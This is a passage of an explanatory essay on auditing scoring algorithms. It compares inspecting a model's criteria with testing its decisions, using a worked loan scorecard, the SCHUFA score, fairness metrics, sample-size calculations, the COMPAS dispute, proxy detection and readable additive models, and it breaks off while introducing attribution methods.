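# Can auditing an algorithm's general criteria replace testing its individual decisions?

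## What does it mean to audit a system's criteria instead of its decisions?

An algorithm audit is a systematic check of an automated system against a set of requirements, such as the law, an industry standard or the developer's own promises. Lawmakers have begun to demand audits of the automated systems that lenders, employers, welfare offices and online platforms use to score and sort people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses a New York City law as its running example. Since 2023, the law has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year.

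Criteria inspection means examining the variables, concepts and rules a system uses to reach its decisions. An auditor can also use decision testing, which means giving the system real or constructed cases and judging the decisions it makes.

### One loan rule, checked twice

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on three criteria. An applicant gets 50 points for having lived at the same address for at least two years, 30 points for holding a credit card that is at least five years old, and 40 points for not having applied to any bank for a new account or card in the past twelve months. The lender grants the loan to anyone who scores 80 points or more.

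The card shows that applicants who have moved house in the last two years can score at most 70 points, 30 from one of the other items and 40 from the other. The lender therefore refuses all of them, even those who meet both of the other criteria. Applicants who haven't moved in that time need to meet only one. Neither sex nor ethnic origin appears on the card, so two applicants who differ only in those respects always get the same answer. Both findings hold for every possible applicant, and the auditor needed no test cases to reach them.

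To test decisions, the auditor runs past borrowers' files through the rule and counts the refusals. The auditor might find that the lender would refuse 25% of one ethnic group and 40% of another. Studying the card alone can't produce those two numbers, because they depend on who has moved lately, which the card doesn't show. Inspection is sometimes enough to settle a claim about every possible input, but the auditor also needs data on a population to settle a claim about what happens to it.

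Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, now publishes a real rule of this kind. Its score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the range for each criterion, so a reader can check that the twelve maximums add up to 999, of which 264 are for a record free of payment defaults. According to SCHUFA, the age of the current address earns up to 94 points, with the maximum from 20 years, and the age of the oldest credit card earns up to 81, with the maximum from 15 years. A 22-year-old therefore cannot get the full 81 points, since they would have needed the card at the age of seven.

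The German consumer federation vzbv collected complaints about SCHUFA's new score, including one from a 22-year-old man who felt that it treated the normal facts of being young as risk factors. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) warns that such cases don't show how common the problem is. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replied that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a score in the good or excellent classes. Both sides can be right, because the man was objecting to a feature of the rule and SCHUFA answered with a fact about a population.

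An auditor who reads a rule also has to assume that it is the one in use. SCHUFA says that only about a quarter of the companies that had bought its older industry scores were using the new one, with about half expected to do so by the end of 2026. In September 2026, journalists from the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also runs models other than the public one, including a separate mortgage score (described in Hesse, 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*).

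### What the auditor examines, and what the auditor can see

Inspecting a system's criteria is different from having access to its internals, and either is possible without the other. People often confuse them because they usually go together. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers mostly have to query a deployed system, while internal teams may see everything.

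The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which borrows "black box", "grey box" and "white box" from software testing and adds a new one.

- With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
- With white-box access, the auditor can also see and run the model's internals. For a neural network these are its weights (the numbers that training has set) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input). Casper and colleagues include the ability to train the model further.
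- Grey-box access covers everything in between, for example the probabilities behind an answer.
- "Outside-the-box" access, the new term, covers material about the system: source code, documentation, training data, details of deployment, the findings of internal tests.

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. An auditor who has the model's weights can run the same kind of test and also inspect every part of the model.

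Now suppose the lender hides its card but returns a score for any applicant the auditor invents. If the auditor already knows the three yes-or-no conditions, four invented applicants are enough to work out the points. One meets none of the conditions and scores 0, and the other three each meet a single condition and score 50, 30 and 40. If the lender returns only "granted" or "refused", eight applicants cover every combination of conditions. The auditor then knows every decision the rule can produce but not the points, because a card with 2, 1 and 1 points and a pass mark of 3 would give the same decisions. The auditor can also find the two-year threshold by varying the length of residence and repeatedly halving the interval in which the answer changes.

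Tramèr and colleagues did this to commercial prediction services, which host a customer's model and sell its answers, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Their targets included logistic regression, a standard scoring model that turns a weighted sum of k variables into a probability p. Such a model obeys the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

The auditor chooses the x values and the service returns p, so each query yields one linear equation in the k + 1 unknowns (the weights w and the constant b), and k + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all. In some experiments this attack recovered a model's coefficients exactly, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017). Extraction still worked when the probabilities were hidden, but it took up to a hundred times as many queries. More recent work extends exact reconstruction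 to random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. According to the summary in *Cutpurse* (2026), that attack relies on a service that also tells people which nearby case would have received a different decision. For a large neural network, an auditor with enough queries can train a close copy, but the copy is also a neural network, and its criteria are presumably no easier to read than those of the original.

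An auditor can also see a system's internals and still judge its decisions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much this access helps. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and had a simulated auditor estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. The auditor had 4 to 100 queries and saw either the predictions alone or the predictions and the classifier's internal layers. Seeing the layers reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own model was large enough to learn from them. The layers added little because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so it can be estimated from the outputs alone.

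Access mattered much more when Goyal and colleagues had the developer cheat by reporting the classifier's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only predictions did no better than chance at catching this, but improved after seeing more of the internal layers. These were toy classifiers with five inputs, so the exact figures may not carry over to real systems. Still, the results suggest that white-box access can help auditors check that the decisions under test are genuine, which is a separate use from reading the system's criteria.

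| | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| **Criteria inspection** | Work out a scoring model's weights from its answers, as in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* | Read the points for each criterion, as anyone can with the public SCHUFA score |
| **Decision testing** | Submit applicants to a hiring tool and compare selection rates by sex and ethnic origin | Estimate a gap between groups with the model's internal layers in view, as Goyal and colleagues did |

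Outside-the-box material fits awkwardly into this table. The documentation for the lender's card is the rule itself, but for a model that learns from data, it describes how somebody made the rule. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently. The documentation can still be revealing. In their example, one of the objectives for Facebook's news feed around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". An outsider with the documents could have questioned that choice straight away, but the company's data scientists needed data to find out that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation.

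*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. This can be confused with auditing the system's own criteria, but the term refers to the criteria set by the law or standard. An auditor could carry out a criterion audit under the New York law without learning which variables the hiring tool uses.

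### Discrimination, proxies, labels and bad quality

Audits of this kind mostly look for discrimination or poor quality. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin on which the law restricts different treatment. A line on the card that gave men 20 extra points would be a clear example. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. The current card might do this if people from immigrant families had moved house more recently than others and the lender could not justify the address line. Length of residence would then be a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a protected attribute. An auditor can suspect a proxy after reading the card, but needs data on who has lived where and for how long to confirm it.

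Nobody has to write the rule by hand, since most scoring models learn their weights from past cases. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is its label. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a company that wants software to find good job applicants and must first decide what "good" means. If the company chooses "rarely late for work", the label puts poorer people at a disadvantage when they live further out and depend on unreliable transport, even before anyone has chosen the model's variables. Past decisions can also serve as labels. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program from its old admissions files, and the program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

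A quality failure is a wrong, unstable or irrelevant basis for a decision, whether or not it harms a protected group. An auditor can see just by reading the card that it is unstable around the two-year mark, where one month's difference in residence changes the score by 50 points. But an auditor can't find a wrong entry by reading the rule, because the entry is in the applicant's file. One person in vzbv's collection disputed the recorded age of their address, and SCHUFA offered to correct it only if they presented a certificate that costs money.

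It is hard to tell whether a criterion is irrelevant just by reading it. Several complainants could not see what moving house had to do with paying bills. SCHUFA answers that, statistically, people who have lived only a short time at an address have a higher risk of payment difficulties. If that is true, the criterion is relevant to the prediction, but only repayment records can show whether it is true.

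### Three measures on one table

Suppose the auditor has the files of 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two ethnic groups, and knows who repaid. The auditor runs each file through the card and notes whether the lender would now refuse that person. A refusal counts as a flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Repaid, not flagged | 70 | 48 |
| Defaulted, flagged | 15 | 24 |
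| Defaulted, not flagged | 5 | 12 |

Statistical parity asks whether the two groups have the same share of flagged people:

gap = | flagged in A / all in A − flagged in B / all in B | = | 25/100 − 40/100 | = 15 percentage points

This is the quantity that Goyal and colleagues had their simulated auditor estimate. It requires no label, only the decisions and each person's group.

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who should not be:

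repaid and flagged / all who repaid = 10/80 = 12.5% in group A, and 16/64 = 25% in group B

The false discovery rate starts from the flagged people and asks how many of them were flagged wrongly:

repaid and flagged / all flagged = 10/25 = 40% in group A, and 16/40 = 40% in group B

So a reliable payer from group B is twice as likely to be refused as one from group A, yet a refusal is equally likely to be a mistake in either group. A lender could publish the 40% figures as proof of equal treatment while a critic publishes the false positive rates as proof of unequal treatment, and both would have calculated correctly. The auditor has to say which measure the requirement refers to before using the counts to judge whether the lender meets it.

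Problems with the label also affect the last two measures. If the lender counted a payment one month late as a default, people would move between the rows and both rates would change, even though the card had not changed. Group membership can also be missing. New York's rules, as Cen and Alur explain, forbid auditors to infer an applicant's sex or ethnicity, so people who did not state theirs are left out of the relevant comparison.

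### Two readings of the question

Whether inspecting criteria can replace testing decisions depends on what "replace" means. On a strong reading, an auditor who has read and accepted every line of the card may approve the system without running anybody through it. On a more modest reading, inspection replaces tests only for particular claims, and the rest are tested with data. For example, an auditor can tell from the card whether anybody gains or loses points for their ethnic origin, but needs data to tell whether the lender refuses reliable payers from both groups equally often.

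Researchers and auditors also disagree about whether an audit needs to look inside the system. Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can never guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, whereas understanding the computation can provide evidence that a type of failure is absent. (Eight queries were enough to determine what was on the lender's card only because the auditor assumed it had three yes-or-no conditions.) Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and the engineers should find out where. She uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated actual people, and does not mind what the reasoning looks like as long as the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination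 tests.

O'Neil seems to be right about refusal rates, since a gap of 15 percentage points exists whatever criteria are on the scorecard. Her method is weaker for people who are not yet in the files. If none of the 200 past borrowers had recently moved while also having an old credit card and a clean year, the test would not reveal that a recent move limits an applicant to 70 points even if they do everything else right.

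## What can testing individual decisions show, and what does it miss?

O'Neil's audits rely on records of how a system treated real people. An auditor with black-box access can also submit applications from invented people. Both methods test individual decisions, but a system can pass one test and fail the other.

### Real records and invented applicants

An auditor using records sorts past cases by group and compares the rates, as in the table of 200 borrowers. Those rates reflect everything that affected the cases, including factors outside the scoring rule, such as wrong entries in people's files or staff who overrode the score. Records can also show whether some of the predictions came true, but a lender learns who repays only from the people it lends to. If it refuses everyone who has recently moved house, its records will never show how many of them would have repaid.

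Invented applicants let the auditor test cases that the records lack. A common design is the flip test, in which the auditor changes one attribute of a case, holds the rest fixed and compares the two outputs. Suppose the auditor submits an application from a woman with three years at her address and a clean year, and then the same application from a man. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, a different answer for the man proves that sex affects the decision. Invented cases can also expose software faults that reading the card would not reveal. For example, if the lender's program treated a blank move-in date as "moved today", a test applicant with a blank date would lose 50 points.

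Passing a flip test proves much less. The lender's card passes every flip test on ethnic origin despite the unequal refusal rates, because the test holds length of residence fixed and so can't detect a disadvantage that works through that proxy. Flipping an attribute can also produce an impossible person, such as a 22-year-old who has held a credit card for 15 years, and the lender's decision about such a person is hard to interpret. Finally, a learned model might use sex only for applicants under 25, which no number of flip tests on 40-year-olds would reveal.

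### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a lender approves 50% of group A and 45% of group B. An auditor who looks at a sample from each group will see two shares that also vary by chance. By convention, auditors want at most a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none (the 5% level), and at least an 80% chance of noticing a gap that is real (80% power). The number of cases they need in each group is roughly

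n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match the 5% and the 80%. Here this gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560 cases per group. Because the formula squares the gap, a gap half as large takes about four times as many cases. Telling 50% from 47.5% would need nearly 6,300 per group.

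The sample of 200 borrowers is too small to measure these gaps precisely. The 15-point gap in refusal rates has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 28 points, so there probably is a gap, but its size is very uncertain. The gap in false positive rates is based on only 80 people who repaid in one group and 64 in the other. Its interval runs from just below zero to about 25 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

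Even careful audits can rely on small groups. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison of error rates by race rests on 43 hospital stays in one group and 31 in the other. The paper's main experiment repeated a fairness audit on the same trained models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. For 17 of the pass-fail verdicts, the margin of error included the pass mark, and six of those verdicts changed with the settings. None of the 43 verdicts whose margin of error excluded the pass mark changed. A narrow pass from a small sample may therefore depend on the computer's numerical settings as well as on which cases happened to be in the sample.

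Rare failures are harder to find than gaps. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in 1,000 and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5%. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A lender that handles a million applications a year could still decide up to 1,000 of them wrongly, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take ten times as many tests. Inspecting the criteria has a clear advantage here, because a line on the card that wrongly penalised one applicant in 10,000 would be in plain view, whereas 3,000 random tests would miss it about three times out of four.

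### Many groups at once

Auditors need even more cases when they look at combinations of attributes, such as older women with an immigrant background. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. At 1,560 cases per group, the auditor would need about 1.6 million cases, evenly spread across the groups. A file of 10,000 people contains fewer than ten per group on average. An auditor who tests all 1,024 groups at the 5% level should also expect about 51 false alarms if the system treats every group the same.

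In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) examine how small a group can be and still support a finding. They object to the usual practice of fixing one tolerated gap for every group, since that treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. Their method instead tests whether chance could explain each group's gap, using the normal curve for large groups and simulation for small ones. If a system refuses half of all people, it must refuse at least nine members of a group of ten before an auditor can call the group disadvantaged. If it refuses 90% of all people, the group must have at least 35 members, and the system must have refused every one of them. An unbiased system would refuse 34 people in a row nearly 3% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. No result from a smaller group could therefore establish a disadvantage, even if one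 existed.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) suggests that better-chosen queries could partly get around this problem. An auditor who estimates each group's approval rate separately needs a number of queries that grows with k/ε², where k is the number of groups and ε is the error the auditor will tolerate. This is the earlier sample-size formula multiplied by the number of groups. Ajarra and Basu instead let the auditor choose queries during the audit. Each query consists of one person from every group, and the answer reveals only how the decisions differ. The auditor must learn the pattern of these differences, with mistakes on at most a share ε of all such queries.

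They prove a lower bound, meaning a number of queries below which no strategy can be sure to succeed. For a fixed, small risk of failure, the bound grows in proportion to

max { D, min { s, 1/ε } }

Here s, called the multi-star number, is the largest number of queries for which there is one baseline pattern and, for each query, another possible pattern that differs from the baseline at that query alone. The auditor cannot rule out any of these other patterns without asking the query where it differs. The quantity D (the Daniely–Shwartz dimension) is the size of the largest set of queries for which every pattern in some collection, not just one, can serve as such a baseline.

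Both numbers depend on what kinds of model the lender might be using. They can be small if the auditor knows that the model is simple, in which case well-chosen queries save a lot of work, but they can be very large if the auditor knows almost nothing about it. The bound applies to measuring the whole pattern of differences, so it doesn't limit an auditor who only wants to measure one gap between two large groups and can simply sample. But it does confirm that, in general, choosing queries cleverly can't make up for knowing little about the model.

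### When the test population is the wrong one

Ajarra and Basu point out that a difference in treatment adds almost nothing to the gap between groups if it affects very few people. An auditor who submits invented or borrowed cases therefore has to make sure they represent the people the algorithm is used on.

Suppose all the lender's applicants have an old credit card and a clean year, so the lender refuses exactly those who have moved in the past two years. Among the real applicants, 10% of group A and 30% of group B have moved, so the groups' refusal rates differ by 20 percentage points. An auditor who takes test cases from a region where the figures are 10% and 12% will measure a gap of only 2 points. Every answer the lender gave was correct, and a larger sample from that region would not correct the auditor's estimate.

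Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, prove how large an audit's error can be when its data come from a different population. In the worst case, the error in the measured gap equals the distance between the two populations, defined as the largest difference between them in the probability of any set of cases. Populations that are 0.1 apart can therefore put the audit off by 10 percentage points. They constructed that case, but they also tested a realistic one. They trained a model on census-type data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then audited it for differences between men and women with data from other US states. The true gap in California was 0.01. With another state's data, the estimate was off by about 0.13 on average. With data from any of six states, including Utah and Nebraska, the auditor would have failed a model that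 treated the sexes almost equally.

Their remedy is for the provider to give the auditor a disguised version of its own data, with noise added or wholly synthetic, together with the model's answers. This removes the mismatch, but the auditor then depends on the provider to supply honest data. More generally, a provider may answer auditors differently from users, or may change the model after the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies the first risk, and *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies the second. A passed test therefore may not show how the model treats users, either now or later.

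### COMPAS: known outcomes, unknown formula

ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, published the best-known test of real outcomes in 2016. It examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The score's maker, Northpointe (now called equivant), did not publish the calculation. ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters matched these people to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted scores of 5 to 10 as "higher risk" and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

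| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Labelled low risk, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

With this many people, chance can't explain the 21-point gap in the first row, but errors in the data make the exact percentages less certain than they look. The reporters checked 400 random cases and found an error rate of 3.75% in the matching. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found an important error in the datasets ProPublica built for the two-year analysis.

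In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, whose title refers to "predictive parity", Northpointe rejected the conclusion of racial bias. By that standard, the relevant row is the third, where a higher-risk label means much the same for both groups. As with the lender's refusals, the dispute was over which measure to use, and knowing the formula wouldn't have settled it.

But ProPublica also made a claim about what influenced the scores. It fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same sex, with similar ages and criminal records and the same later outcome. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* uses this result to answer the objection that black defendants were simply rearrested more often. The missing formula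 matters a lot here, because ProPublica was using the regression to infer something about the criteria from the decisions.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula from the records. Northpointe's guide for practitioners printed an equation in which each additional year of age lowers the score by the same amount. If that were true, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history, would lie on a straight line, but they lie on a curve. They estimated that the general score falls by 0.056 per year up to age 33, but by only 0.021 per year after 50. Race is correlated with age in these data, so a regression that handles age badly can attribute some of age's effect to race. After subtracting the age curve, they trained several models to predict the rest of the score,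 with and without race. The best model had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history.

This doesn't settle the matter either. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, but the regression ProPublica published sorts people into three age bands. The bands are also crude, since they put a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old in the same group, but that is a different flaw. Rudin and colleagues' own reconstruction lacks all 22 questionnaire items on education, work and drug use that feed into the general score. At least one question on the form, about how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage, looks like a proxy for poverty. They acknowledge that only the company could verify their hypotheses.

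They also found that a model based only on age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. The gap in false positive rates is therefore equally compatible with a formula that uses only age and one that relies heavily on questions about jobs and money. Those two formulas would call for very different responses from a court. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* acknowledged at the time that nobody outside Northpointe could see what was driving the disparity. The company had told the reporters that education and employment were among the factors, but it did not disclose the specific calculations.

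Even the number of inputs to COMPAS was disputed. Many descriptions mention 137 questions, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a university study from 2026, still gives that figure. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant insisted that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the questions assess a person's needs. Some of the confusion may come from counting questions rather than inputs, since one input can summarise many questions. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) count up to 26 questions behind the score for violent crime. They also report that Northpointe by then called its printed equation an informal description and was trying to publish the model under a patent.

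The secrecy also affected individuals. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after he was refused parole. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the mistake had affected his score. ProPublica's tables describe groups, so they couldn't help him show this. Anyone able to run the software could have checked with a flip test, by entering his form once with the wrong answer and once with the right one and comparing the scores.

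## How are the variables and rules of a scoring model inspected?

Rudin and colleagues had to infer the COMPAS formula from court records because Northpointe had not published it. Auditors often have more access. A lender's compliance staff have the variable list and the trained model, and an outside auditor may be able to submit cases to the model. With either kind of access, an auditor can learn a good deal about a model that scores people from a table of variables, such as the models lenders use and those Rotterdam and Amsterdam used to look for welfare fraud.

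### The variable list and the label

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who check US lending models for discrimination. One interviewee said most firms start by reading through the variables. Reviewers look for protected attributes and ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Red variables are barred from models, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit. On the lender's card, the age of the credit card might be green and length of residence yellow.

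The auditor should examine the label just as closely, checking what counts as the outcome, over what period it is measured, and whose outcomes the records contain. A faulty label can cause discrimination by itself, as in the "rarely late for work" example, and the auditor can't detect this from the variable list.

This review takes little effort but relies on intuition. A doctor checking the variables of a model that predicts pneumonia deaths would surely approve asthma, but asthma turned out to be the dangerous variable, and the danger was visible only in how the model used it.

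### Measuring proxies

An auditor with data on applicants' ethnic origin can replace a hunch about proxies with a number. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed training a model to predict the protected attribute from all the permitted variables together. They score it by its balanced error rate, which gives both groups equal weight:

BER = ½ × (share of group A assigned to B + share of group B assigned to A)

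Guessing at random gives a balanced error of ½. Feldman and colleagues connect the balanced error to a US employment regulator's rule of thumb that one group's success rate should not fall below 80% of the other's. In the earlier example of 200 past borrowers, the lender would approve 75% of group A and 60% of group B, a ratio of exactly 0.8. Someone who guessed that every approved borrower was in group A and every refused borrower was in group B would be wrong for 25% of group A and 60% of group B, so the balanced error is 42.5%.

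They prove that this works in general. If a rule breaks the 80% standard while approving a share β of the disadvantaged group, its decisions predict group membership with a balanced error of at most

½ − β/8

With β = 0.6 this is again 42.5%. The rule uses only the permitted variables, so if nothing can predict the group from them that well, no rule built on them can break the standard in this population, at that approval rate or a higher one. The auditor doesn't need to examine the lender's own rule to get this guarantee.

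However, the guarantee holds only with the best possible predictor, and a poor one will make the variables look safer than they are. The guarantee also weakens when approvals are rare. A lender that approves 2% of group A and 1% of group B approves B at half the rate, yet guessing the group from its decisions gives a balanced error of 49.5%. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) likewise objects that a high balanced error does not by itself rule out a disparity.

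If the variables predict the group well, the auditor learns only that a rule could use them as a proxy. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which deals with insurance, describes a way to check whether a particular model does so. The auditor fits the model twice, with and without the protected attribute, and compares the other coefficients. If the points for long residence fell from 50 to 20 once ethnic origin was in the model, that would suggest that 30 of them had been a proxy for origin. The comparison is reliable only if the rest of the model is sound, as the dispute over age in ProPublica's regression showed.

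Some variables give people away only at certain values. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore divides each variable into ranges and looks for the one with the highest share of group members. (Sharma works for the lending marketplace Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on the method.) The test flags the variable if that share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

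where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is how many times likelier a member must be than a non-member to fall in the range. With B = 19, the threshold is 83% for a group that makes up 20% of applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A single fixed threshold would let proxies for small groups slip through.

Averages can miss such pockets almost completely. In one of Sharma's simulations, the group made up 20% of the population but about 91% of the people in the variable's most revealing range, yet the variable's correlation with group membership was only 0.02. In a well-known census dataset, birth in the United States scored higher on a standard measure of association with being Asian or Pacific Islander than birth in China, India or Vietnam, where few people in the data were born.

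Searching for the highest share can mislead, because among many small ranges one will have a high share by luck. Sharma therefore recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval. US lenders also rarely know an applicant's ethnic origin, so they estimate it from surname and address. If the estimate averages 0.9 for true members and 0.1 for everyone else, a range with 95% members appears to have 86%. The share can be corrected for this error, but not for postcode, because the estimate already uses the address. Several variables can also each pass the test and still reveal group membership in combination, which the method of Feldman and colleagues would detect.

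Nobody has set a limit on how strong a proxy can be, and Black and colleagues heard repeatedly that US regulators give no figures. Besides reviewing variables, the firms compare outcomes by group for the models they consider riskiest.

### Reading coefficients and curves

The lender's card is a small additive model, a sum of separate contributions. The general form is

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

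For a yes-or-no outcome, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), as in the logistic regression above. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In logistic regression every f is a straight line. Other additive models let f bend or jump, and some add terms for pairs of variables. An auditor can plot each f and look for one that slopes the wrong way or jumps for no good reason.

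A well-known fault found this way comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another system produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

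The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was below average. A hospital that treated them as outpatients because of the prediction would have taken away the care that had kept them alive. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair that, but they didn't know what else the networks might have learned, perhaps about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could change the asthma weight by hand.

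Caruana, Lou and colleagues tell this story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and return to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables. They fitted an additive model with ten pair terms. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor, was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these had the same cause as the asthma effect but had not confirmed it.

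Other curves revealed peculiarities in the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The value was 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had not thought normal rates worth recording. The curve for age jumped at 67 and at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact.

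Testing decisions on the hospitals' own records would probably not have caught the asthma problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care, so the predictions of low risk came true. People found the problem by reading the model, but only because they knew some medicine, and the explanation came from knowing how hospitals treated these patients.

The asthma term also can't be read as the effect of asthma, because it depends on which other variables the model includes. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that the asthma effect would likely have changed sign if the model had also had a variable for the care patients received. Caruana and colleagues warn more generally that curves change when someone adds or removes a correlated variable. This makes the model harder to repair. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) uses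 an editing tool to delete the asthma effect, which gives patients with asthma an average risk, but concedes that their real risk may be higher.

A readable model can also have too many terms for a person to review. The same 2015 paper includes a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues looked at the largest terms for three individual patients rather than trying to go through them all.

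### Average responses and importance

A neural network has no separate curves to draw, and neither do gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The auditor can compute an average-response curve instead (the usual name is partial dependence):

PD(v) = average, over everyone in the file, of the score they would get if their value were v

This amounts to running a flip test on everybody at once, for a series of values. It requires only queries to the model. For an additive model without pair terms, it recovers the model's own curve, apart from a constant.

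Like the flip test, it also includes impossible applicants, such as the 22-year-old who has had a credit card for 15 years. Averaging can hide opposite effects. If long residence added 50 points for applicants over 40 and subtracted 50 for younger ones, and the file contained equal numbers of both, the curve would be flat.

Importance measures rank variables by how much the model depends on them. Caruana and colleagues list three measures and consider none of them the correct one: the loss of AUC when the variable is removed, how well the variable predicts alone, and the largest contribution it makes to anyone's score. The rankings can differ a lot, because a variable that matters for only 1% of people may change their scores greatly while barely affecting overall accuracy.

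An importance score usually doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the model's prediction. Asthma could appear halfway down a list of these scores and nobody would suspect that its effect ran the wrong way. Correlated variables can also hide each other's importance. If a lender's model contained both how long an applicant has lived at the current address and the date of the last move, an auditor could remove either one and retrain without losing any accuracy, and might conclude that neither mattered. Most of the lending staff whom Black and colleagues interviewed look for less discriminatory models by dropping one variable at a time, so they presumably have the same problem.

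### What an attribution can't tell the auditor

An attribution is a number for how much one variable contributed to one person's score. Two popular methods are SHAP, which compares outputs with and without a variable across many combinations of the others, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference case to the actual one. Both are "complete", meaning that the attributions add up to the gap between this person's score and a baseline:

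φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₖ = score of this person − average score of the baseline cases

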